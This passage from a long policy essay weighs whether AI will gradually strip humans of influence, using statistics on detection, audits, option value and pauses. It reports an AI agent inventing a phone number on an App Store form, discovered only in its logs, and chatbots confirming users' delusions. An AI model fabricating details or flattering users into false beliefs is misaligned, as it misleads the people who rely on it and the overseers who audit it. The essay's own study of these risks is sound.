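Encryption and bomb-making instructions are information, which people can copy easily. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this physical bottleneck is why controls on them have partly worked, at enormous expense. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. A supporter of restrictions would answer that training the best models takes very large numbers of advanced chips. The better precedent therefore depends on whether a proposed rule targets published models, which are rather like encryption software, or the ability to train new ones, which is somewhat more like uranium. Neither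 precedent has much to do with the delegation bill, which wouldn't restrict anyone's access to information or materials.

### Whether AI belongs with earlier technologies

All these comparisons depend on whether AI is the same kind of thing as the earlier cases. The best long-run evidence for the normal-technology view may be that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, despite repeated waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same figure but doubt that the share will hold once machines can do whole jobs.

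Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to find new work specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to controlling machines. Jedlička adds that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A century of stable figures is compatible with what either side expects.

A record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. If the true risk of disaster had been 28% on every flight, a run of nine successes would still have happened about 5% of the time. If there have been 20 general-purpose technologies and none permanently disempowered humanity, the same calculation can't exclude a risk as high as 14% for each. The true risk could be far lower, and there may be excellent reasons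 to think electricity never posed this danger. But those reasons would come from understanding electricity rather than from the record, and they might not apply to AI.

A simple calculation shows how much the risk estimate depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI belongs with electricity and computers, and puts the chance of a permanent loss of human influence at 0.1% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that AI doesn't belong in the class, so even perfect knowledge of past technologies couldn't bring the estimate below 2%. The 20% has no sound basis, as Narayanan and Kapoor would object, but neither does the 90%, which their rule in effect sets at 100% until someone produces specific evidence to the contrary.

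The rule works reasonably well for questions about pace, such as how quickly a school system needs to retrain teachers, because many technologies have spread through many organisations and a government can correct a wrong guess. It works less well for a permanent loss of influence, which has no comparable record. Evidence about AI itself would help more there. Researchers could check whether displaced workers keep finding tasks that machines can't do, whether firms can use AI agents without first reorganising, and whether agencies that have delegated a decision can still make it without the system.

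Historical comparisons are more useful to a parliament deciding what to look for. Electrification suggests that reorganising large institutions usually takes years or decades, so it is reasonable to pass a delegation law with a review date. The oil states are a reason to track how much of the government's revenue still comes from its citizens' work. Tobacco is a reason to find out who paid for studies concluding that delegation is safe. Swine flu is a reason to distrust any rule, even a reassuring one, that rests on a few past cases.

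## Whether a slow loss of human influence would be noticed in time

Knowing the signs of lost human influence helps a parliament only if they appear while it can still act on them. Normal-technology authors mostly expect that they would. They argue that AI spreads step by step, and that at each step people can see how well it works and change course. Structural theorists reply that AI could pass all of these checks while people lost influence, because most of them measure whether AI works and very few measure who is in charge.

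Good examples support the feedback argument. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how developers improved self-driving cars by repeatedly testing them, each time in slightly more realistic conditions, then collecting data and refining them. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. Regulators also responded to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, by introducing circuit breakers that halt trading in an emergency.

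The flash crash and the sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases were both visible failures, though. If the tool had caught nearly all cases, the hospital would have kept it, probably rightly, and some years later fewer doctors would have had much practice at spotting sepsis without it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to make AI prove itself in minor jobs first. That is good protection against a bad system, but it also steadily moves decisions from people to machines when the system is good.

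In one version of this slow loss, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people stay rich while losing their share of economic decisions, and rapid growth could mask the change. Citizens could also keep voting after their votes had stopped having much effect on important decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority.

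Narayanan and Kapoor partly share this view. They warn that if a human must approve every AI decision, either the human tends to become a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits and monitoring. In a 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan also said that using AI agents as black boxes would lead people to "gradually give up control over time". He described a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. His remedy is to master a task first, and he spends about ten hours a week on learning and experimenting, time that an official with a backlog of benefit claims is unlikely to have.

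### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a clean record should reassure anyone. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that people in their country are gradually losing influence to AI. Auditors look for signs and find none. Let h be the chance that a real process would stay hidden from such an audit, and suppose that if there were no such process, the auditors would find nothing 95% of the time. The probability that the process is real is then

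P(real, given no signs) = 0.2h / (0.2h + 0.8 × 0.95).

If h is 0.8, the probability falls only from 20% to about 17%. If h is 0.1, it falls to about 3%. Two people could therefore agree on the starting probability and the auditors' findings but disagree about whether to worry because they disagree about h. A clean record is always some evidence of absence if a real process would have made a clean record less likely, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is too strong.

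An audit that checks only whether decisions were correct will overlook the same thing every year, so the tenth clean result adds very little to the first. If h were 0.8 and each year's audit instead had an independent chance of finding something, ten clean years would bring the probability down to about 4%.

The higher structural theorists set h, the chance of a clean record despite a real loss of influence, the less an alarm can support their view. At 0.95, neither a clean record nor an alarm would be evidence either way, because alarms would be equally common with and without a real loss. At 0.8, an alarm would raise the probability of a real loss from 20% to 50%, and at 0.1 it would raise it to 82%. Anyone who thinks the present measures would rarely detect a loss therefore has a good reason to want better ones, and should be willing to specify in advance which results would change their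 mind.

### How long a slow trend stays hidden

Even a measure of the right thing could take years to show a decline. Suppose statisticians could score human influence on a scale of 0 to 100 once a year. The true score falls by 0.5 points a year, but each reading also moves up or down at random, typically by about 2 points. After n annual readings, the standard error of the estimated trend, meaning its typical error, is

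2 / √(n(n² − 1)/12).

After five readings the standard error is 0.63, which is larger than the trend. After ten it is 0.22, and the trend is a little more than twice the standard error. Twice is a common threshold for taking a trend seriously, but there is still roughly a 40% chance that random error will keep the estimate below it. The statisticians would need about 13 readings for a 90% chance of passing the threshold.

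The example is optimistic because it assumes that each year's noise is independent of the previous year's. In practice, a recession or a change of government would affect the score for several years. If half of each year's deviation carried over into the next, the trend would take about 13 readings instead of ten to reach twice its standard error. If the shocks never faded, it would take 65.

Better measurement helps a good deal. Halving the noise would cut the number of readings needed from ten to six. Quarterly readings would reach the threshold in just under six years if their errors were independent.

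Whether ten years is too long depends on how fast AI spreads and how much influence people can lose before the loss becomes irreversible. In the earlier example of firms handing their investment decisions to AI, the practice could go from 10% of firms to 90% in about nine years, so the trend might become clear only when nearly all firms had adopted it. A normal-technology author could fairly reply that the index would have lost only 4.5 points by then, which a society can probably withstand. But nobody knows how large a loss would be too much, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as an open research question.

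There is no agreed index of human influence, so a parliament that wanted ten annual readings would have to wait until at least the mid-2030s for the last one.

### Social media as a test case

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples poses a problem for the feedback argument. Social media recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, and critics have blamed them for many social ills. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that the companies arguably paid too little attention to safety, that TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, and that regulators were slow to act.

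Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with transport. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the crash to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Tracing a teenager's unhappiness or a country's bitter politics to a social media feed is much harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the research as inconclusive and contested. Transport has also had over a century longer to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

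A slow loss of human influence would be hard to notice partly because it would be hard to find unaffected people to compare with AI users. Tobacco researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers. That comparison is harder with social media, because people who never use it still live among friends, journalists and voters who do, so any effect on politics or culture reaches them too. A loss of human influence also might not produce a symptom that individuals could report.

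Parents, journalists and politicians complained loudly about social media, but researchers couldn't establish how much of what they complained about was due to the feeds. The harm may also be smaller than the critics believe, so social media can't be cited as a proven disaster that regulators missed. The safer conclusion is that billions of people can use a technology for well over a decade without researchers agreeing on what it has done to society. That is a reason to set h fairly high for diffuse harms.

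In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that most observers hadn't foreseen the harm flattering chatbots could do, including the delusions people call "AI psychosis". Many had predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which hadn't happened by then. The delusions at least affected identifiable people, but a government that listed warning signs in 2022 would probably have watched for the wrong thing.

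Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Both kinds can occur in the same benefits office. If an AI system wrongly refuses a disability benefit, the claimant can appeal and a tribunal can find the error. But officials may also gradually forget how to assess claims, and that gives no claimant anything to appeal against.

### What conversations with Claude can reveal

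Some researchers have tried to measure disempowerment directly. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic worked on it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had helped develop the idea of gradual disempowerment.

The researchers counted people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they held false beliefs about it, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

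Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's picture of reality (by confirming a delusion, for instance), appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures probably a lower bound, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

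These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people were affected. If the most common kind of severe case were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one in three chance of having at least one in that year, but the cases almost certainly cluster among fewer people. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

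The ratings are also less precise than readers might expect from such a large sample. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating except when the human chose "severe."

Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may also have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its assistant on such ratings alone could make the problem worse even as users became more satisfied. But the ratings capture only how people felt at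 the time, and some may have changed their minds later.

The study's main limitation for the structural argument is that it examined one conversation at a time. It may be unwise to ask Claude about every decision for three years, but each transcript could look the same as one from a person who asked for help with a single decision. The study also doesn't count a lost skill as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. An official who used Claude to draft competent assessments all day would probably count as a harmless technical user, even if nobody in the office could still write one unaided. *Who's in Charge?* itself distinguishes what it measures from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

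### Labour's share, government decisions and other indicators

Of existing measures, labour's share of income comes closest to showing how much an economy needs people. It could give earlier warning than wages, which can keep rising while labour's share falls. But it could also fall because companies gained monopoly power, and it could hold steady while people did less of substance in their jobs. Narayanan expects knowledge workers to become more like crane operators, with machines doing the heavy lifting and people in control. Payroll data would look much the same if these workers stopped exercising that control.

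Kulveit and colleagues propose a wider set of indicators, though they admit that for many social systems there is no outside reference point for judging the results. Some of their suggestions, and the ways each could mislead, are:

| Indicator | Could look healthy while people lost influence if... | Could look alarming while people kept influence if... |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | workers approved whatever AI drafted | most citizens owned enough capital to replace their wages |
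| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | executives signed decisions they hadn't examined | owners set the goals and could reverse any decision |
| Share of popular content that AI mainly creates | human writers took their opinions from AI | people directed the AI closely |
| Complexity of legislation | AI systems decided how to apply short, simple laws | citizens had reliable help in understanding long ones |
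| How well democratic processes affect outcomes | AI had shaped what voters wanted | courts blocked popular policies for good reasons |

Using many indicators at once would help with the blind spots. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single statistic can capture the spread of AI agents, and combines figures on investment, companies' use of AI, robots, electricity and jobs. Most of these measure how much AI there is, not how much influence people have. A long list also produces more false alarms. If a government watched 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, it would have a 64% chance of at least one each year. It would need to decide beforehand which combinations of alarms were serious.

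Some researchers prefer to define human influence mathematically. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures power by people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, but leaves out their ability to influence one another, which is a large part of politics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, no meaningful human agency, to 1, strong human influence. It acknowledges that the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a society where everyone had lost some influence or one where a small group had kept nearly all of it.

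Human influence over government decisions should be easier to measure than human influence in general, because agencies keep records. But no government appears to publish how many of its decisions adopt an AI system's draft unchanged. Even that figure would be hard to interpret. If officials changed 20% of drafts one year and 5% a few years later, the AI might have improved, or the officials might have stopped reading them.

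An agency could test whether its officials still check AI drafts carefully by planting mistakes in them. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to their screens. Suppose an agency slipped 100 flawed drafts into its officials' work each year and removed them before they could affect a claimant. If officials caught 80 in the first year and 65 in the second, the fall would be about 2.4 times its standard error. The agency could therefore detect within a year a decline that a national index might take ten years to show. The test would measure how well officials check drafts before signing them, but not whether they could do the work without AI.

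### Early warnings from the normal-technology side

Normal-technology authors also want better measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track". They want researchers to record how intensively people use AI, whether it assists workers or replaces them, and how much is at stake in its use. Kulveit and colleagues likewise want to know when AI helps people and when it displaces their influence. The US National Academies, in *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (2024), recommended tracking AI use by businesses and workers in real time, which could supply some of this data.

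Kapoor and Narayanan's own measuring work concentrates on what AI can do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, because developers can train it on tasks very like the test. Benchmarks can also understate ability, because a capable model may fail when a CAPTCHA blocks it. An open-world evaluation gives an AI agent one long, messy task in a real setting. People may help with incidental obstacles, and researchers read the record of what the agent did.

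In their first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, write a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent needed avoidable help once, after it lost track of some login details. Building and submitting the app cost $25. The whole run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had replied.

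The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it, because other people could soon use agents to flood the store with apps. They see early warning as the main value of such tests for governments. AI spreads more slowly than its capabilities improve, so showing what an agent can only just do gives institutions time to prepare. *Artificial Canaries*, a book chapter on early warning signs, similarly recommends concentrating on uses of AI that are close to deployment but haven't yet had visible effects, since it may be too late to shape them once those effects appear.

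Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and that other researchers may struggle to reproduce it. A larger problem for detecting a slow loss of influence is that the experiment measured only capability. It showed that an agent could soon do a certain job, but an agency with that agent could use it cautiously, recklessly or not at all.

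A phone number the agent invented is more relevant to the structural argument. Apple's form asked for a number, the agent made one up, and Apple approved the app with the false number and a sound switch that did nothing. The researchers found the invented number only by reading the agent's logs. An auditor who looked only at approved decisions would have missed it, much as an auditor of benefit decisions could miss that nobody had read them.

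When Kapoor and colleagues announced the project in April 2026, they hoped to produce early warnings in other areas over the following year, and planned to cover AI research, AI governance, complex software and physical tasks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also ask the government to build early warning systems as part of resilience. Their examples mostly concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which a new capability is itself the warning. To detect gradual disempowerment, a government would also have to track what its own institutions could no longer do.

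The open-world method could be adapted to test whether people can still do work they have handed to AI. Alongside a test of whether an AI agent can do an office's work, the office could switch off its AI system for two weeks and see whether its staff can still do that work. Claimants would wait longer, and managers would probably hate it. But the office would learn how much of the work its staff could take back, which it could not learn from figures on wages, growth or customer satisfaction.

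## How irreversible harm changes the amount of evidence needed

Suppose the benefits office switches off its AI system for two weeks, and its staff get through 70% of their normal work, down from 80% the year before. The drop could be an early sign of lost capacity or just a bad fortnight. Parliament must decide whether the result is worrying enough to act on, which depends on both the statistics and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

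The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because an accepted hypothesis might be false, the amount of evidence needed to accept it depends on how serious a mistake would be. He compared testing a drug for a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. The drug needs much stronger evidence of safety, because a mistake could kill people. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

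Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis without accepting it, and leave the decision to someone else. That would be sensible in AI policy if both sides trusted the probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't.

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements also affect how researchers describe their evidence. In one of her examples, groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and they counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours leads to more false alarms, while leaving them out means missing more real cancers. Someone auditing the benefits office would similarly have to decide whether an official who spent 40 seconds on a file before signing it had reviewed it. Two auditors could therefore report different rates of human review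 from identical records.

### A threshold for acting

A simple calculation shows how the cost of each mistake affects the standard of evidence. Let p be the probability that a risk is real and L the loss if it is. Acting costs K and averts a share e of the loss. Acting is worthwhile if

p × e × L > K, or p > K/(eL).

If K is 1, L is 50 and e is 0.5, the government should act once the probability exceeds 4%.

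Irreversibility matters mainly because it makes L larger. Suppose a loss of human influence does society 1 unit of harm a year. If people could recover their influence after five years, L would be 5 and the threshold would be 40%. If the loss lasted 50 years, L would be 50 and the threshold would be 4%. To reach 40%, someone who started with a probability of 2% would need evidence about 33 times as likely to appear if the risk were real as if it weren't. To reach 4%, they would need evidence only about twice as likely. This is a good reason to lower the standard of evidence for permanent harms, but whoever wants to act still has the burden of proving that the probability is above 4%.

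So far, the calculation treats a needless restriction as a waste of K and nothing worse. But a restriction could also do harm, for instance by leaving hospitals with weaker defences or by concentrating power in a few companies. If it does harm H when the risk isn't real, acting is worthwhile only if

p > (K + H)/(eL + H).

If H is 5, the threshold rises from 4% to 20%. The normal-technology argument that restrictions can backfire can therefore justify a standard of evidence five times as high, even if catastrophe is no less likely.

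However, a fixed H matters less as L grows. If L were 5,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.24%. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) reasons roughly this way in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calling the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. To counter this reasoning, a normal-technology author has to argue that restriction could do comparably large harm. If H were always a tenth of L, the threshold would never fall below about 17%, however bad the catastrophe.

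Narayanan and Kapoor do argue something like this, since they think limiting access to AI could make catastrophes more likely. They also doubt that such limits would work, which implies a low e. If a restriction averted only 5% of the original loss of 50, and H were still 5, the threshold would be 80%, and if it averted nothing, no probability would justify it. Public arguments about AI tend to be about p, but how well the proposed measure works can matter just as much.

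### The value of waiting to learn

A government can also wait and decide later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own, called option value, if one of the options is irreversible and more information is expected.

Suppose a country can use a new AI system for two periods. The system has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 100. Otherwise, the country gains 10 in each period. Deploying the system now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

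If the country waits one period and learns whether the system is safe, it will deploy only if it is, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting gives up an expected gain of 9 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 10. If the country waits and learns nothing, deploying in the second period has an expected value of 9 − 10 = −1, so it would do better not to deploy, and waiting is worth 0.

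The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely the delay is to reveal the truth. That chance must exceed 89% for waiting to beat immediate deployment. A larger irreversible loss lowers this threshold. With a permanent loss of 150, deploying now would be worth only 3, and waiting for research would be better even if the research had only a one-in-three chance of revealing the truth.

The more firmly structural theorists believe that nobody could detect a loss of influence until it was too late, the less they can appeal to option value. They would have to argue instead that the expected loss is large enough to rule out deployment even if nobody learns anything, which in this example requires a permanent loss of more than 180. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at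 about 50%. At that probability, deployment in the example would be worth −40, so the case against it wouldn't need option value. But few people confidently give gradual disempowerment a probability that high.

### What a small trial can reveal

A country could also learn by trying the system on a small scale. A trial at a tenth of full scale has an expected value of −0.1 in the first period, compared with −1 for full use. If the trial reveals the truth, the country can expect to gain 9 afterward, so the whole plan is worth 8.9. That is almost as good as learning the truth without any loss, and better than deploying everywhere.

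*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes a similar case. A company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. By running a pilot, it can learn something without committing to full deployment. The paper cautions that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to continue or stop, a limit on the losses, and a meaningful decision still to make. A benefits office that dismisses its assessors at the start of a pilot would fail at least part of this test.

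The main question is whether small-scale use would reveal a harm that arises only in aggregate. If one office stops training assessors, it can later hire some from the next county's office, so a pilot in one office would correctly show that the office can reverse its decision. But if every office stopped training assessors, none could reverse the decision this way because there would be nobody to hire.

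In the numerical example, a harm like this would not appear during the trial, which would bring a gain of 1 whether or not the system was dangerous at full scale. A government that took this result as proof of safety and then deployed the system everywhere would expect to lose 1 in the second period, for an expected total of 0. Keeping the system small for both periods would be worth 2. But deploying it everywhere at once would still be worth 8, so an uninformative trial isn't in itself a reason to keep the system small.

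A larger trial may solve part of the problem. If a trial covers a share s of the country, reveals the truth, and does damage proportional to its size, the plan is worth 9 − s, or 8.5 for a trial covering half the country. A government could therefore let every office in one region delegate and see whether the region could still recruit and train assessors. It would have to stop those offices from hiring from other regions, because outside hires would hide any shortage.

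In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan accepts that his position assumes a clear warning sign will appear before it is too late. If none came, he thinks the most likely reason would be that people hadn't done enough beforehand. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which defenders can study one at a time. But if a harm appears only once most institutions have changed, doing enough beforehand might require a very large and deliberately inconvenient experiment.

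*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. Using it is risky because the technology is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The paper recommends speed limits that a regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, because going more slowly now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. For the delegation bill, that could mean capping the share of offices that may delegate and raising the cap only after some offices have shown they can take the work back.

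### The Collingridge dilemma

A later decision may be better informed but harder to carry out. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

For example, refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and carmakers came to design engines that relied on it. Some scientists warned about poisoning from the start, but stronger evidence took decades to accumulate. By then, removing the lead meant changing refineries and cars worldwide. The last country to sell leaded petrol for ordinary cars stopped in 2021.

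Collingridge's dilemma resembles the "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues, but it also explains why the standard of evidence can rise while a government waits. In the first threshold calculation, acting cost 1, averted half of a loss of 50 and was worthwhile if the probability of the loss was above 4%. Suppose that ten years later the same rule costs 2, because agencies have to rehire and retrain people, and averts only a tenth of the loss. The threshold is then 40%. If the evidence raises the probability from 3% to 30% over those ten years, a government that follows the calculation will decline to act both times.

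A normal-technology author could reply that control sometimes gets easier over time. Car safety improved once engineers had studied enough crashes, and software companies learned to issue patches quickly. Whether AI follows this pattern probably depends on what people are trying to control. A flaw in a model may be easier to fix after a few years of use, but a skill that nobody in an office has practised for ten years is unlikely to be easier to recover.

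Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct, since he didn't expect forecasts to improve enough to solve the problem. Under the delegation bill, that might mean requiring each agency to keep some teams that work without AI. The rule would cost money every year, but it would keep changing course from getting harder over time.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to write a rule for irreversible harm. Its most widely cited version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

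This is a weak form of the precautionary principle. A government can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it can still decide not to act because a measure costs too much or the threat is too unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this version, since they allow that precaution is sometimes justified.

Stronger forms of the precautionary principle create a duty to take precautions. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and campaigners in 1998, calls for precautionary measures even if cause and effect are not fully established, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because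 of the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content. Their argument would be harder to extend to gradual disempowerment, which need not kill anyone.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong precaution mainly because it can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. A principle that prohibits any serious risk would prohibit both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein argues that people who think the principle clearly favors one option are usually looking at only some of the risks.

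In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) illustrates what people might lose by waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 400 with it. If they cared only about their own life expectancy, they would accept up to a 90% chance that it killed them immediately. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

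In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. One obvious weakness is that Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive now, so the loss of all future generations counts for nothing. The comparison with surgery is also imperfect because patients usually choose for themselves. Still, it undermines the idea that waiting is automatically safe, mainly when waiting means halting advanced AI, since nobody expects routine uses such as automated tax audits to extend lives by centuries.

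Philosophers have tried to defend the principle against Sunstein's objection. Stephen Gardiner restricts it to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities and some options could lead to an unacceptable outcome. Daniel Steel instead requires proportionality, which includes a consistency test that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also prohibit it. Among the measures that pass, Steel would choose the least costly.

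Steel's test helps to separate proposals about AI. Suppose the rule is to restrict anything that could plausibly lead to a permanent loss of human influence. A worldwide ban on training advanced AI might fail the test, because the powers needed to enforce it could plausibly lead to such a loss too. A requirement that agencies keep enough skilled officials to run without AI would pass easily, because it is very hard to see how that could permanently disempower anybody.

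### Restrictions that are hard to undo

People who would have to live under a restriction can therefore ask how reversible it is. On a panel about artificial general intelligence in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). If Hodak is right, reversing the ban would also require the government to dismantle the surveillance, and officials might not want to give up those powers. However, a limit on the largest data centres would need far less surveillance than a ban on everything a person could train at home.

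A pause could also be hard to reverse for economic reasons. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that recent AI progress depends on a wave of investment. If a pause interrupted that investment, investors might not return, and progress would depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. But chips would keep getting cheaper during the pause, so this argument supports a long delay better than a permanent stop. Grace thinks society probably wouldn't go an extremely long time without restarting AI development, because people wouldn't forget about something so useful.

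Neither author can prove this, but the possible mistakes seem to differ in size. A 20-year delay could lead to many deaths if AI would have cured major diseases, while a permanent loss of human influence could affect everyone who lived afterwards. The harms are closer in size if the restriction leaves a few governments or companies permanently in charge, so the risk of entrenched power is a stronger objection to a ban than lost investment.

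Governments and companies can design restrictions to be easier to undo. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company could stop training more capable models and resume if others didn't follow. During the pause, it would move its researchers to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, so it could restart fairly quickly. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

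A law can avoid some of this ambiguity with an expiry date. If the delegation law lapsed after five years unless parliament renewed it, its supporters would have to make their case again with better evidence. But five years might be too short to detect a slow decline, as the earlier calculation of noisy annual readings showed. The law could then lapse either because it had worked or because nobody could yet tell whether there was a decline.

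In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can fix categories too early. If a law labelled all of "benefits adjudication" high-risk, it would treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that decides claims. New tasks would also appear that its drafters hadn't imagined. Agencies would build their procedures around the labels, which would make the labels harder to change. A delegation bill that required agencies to show they could take back any important decision would avoid much of this problem, because it wouldn't need a list of approved and forbidden uses.

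### Kokotajlo and Erdil on pausing too early

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed when to pause AI development. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Erdil co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* before joining Google DeepMind. In his introduction to the episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that the two agreed on much more than expected.

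Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI systems could soon make AI research so efficient that progress would accelerate enormously, even with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil put the chance of this over the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Unless the companies slowed down substantially, he expected people would probably lose control within a couple of years. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Still, they agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that the world needed a workable plan in either case. Both also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty.

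The threshold calculation shows why people with such different forecasts can agree on so much. Suppose half of such accelerations would end in a permanent loss of control. Erdil's probability of that outcome would then be 5% to 10%, and Kokotajlo's would be above 25%. Both should support restricting AI if the threshold for doing so were 4%, but only Kokotajlo should if it were 20%. The difference between their forecasts matters much more if restrictions do serious harm. Erdil might reject the figure of one half, however, since the two also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people.

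Erdil thought it was too early to pause. The episode's subtitle was "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause needs public support to last. If people didn't see the point of it, they might abandon it and be less willing to try again when the danger was greater. This argument differs from the view that a government should wait for harm before it acts.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a related choice, which is when to insert a fixed period of safety research into the development of AI. The hazard at the start of that period is

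w = h(F) × e^(−S),

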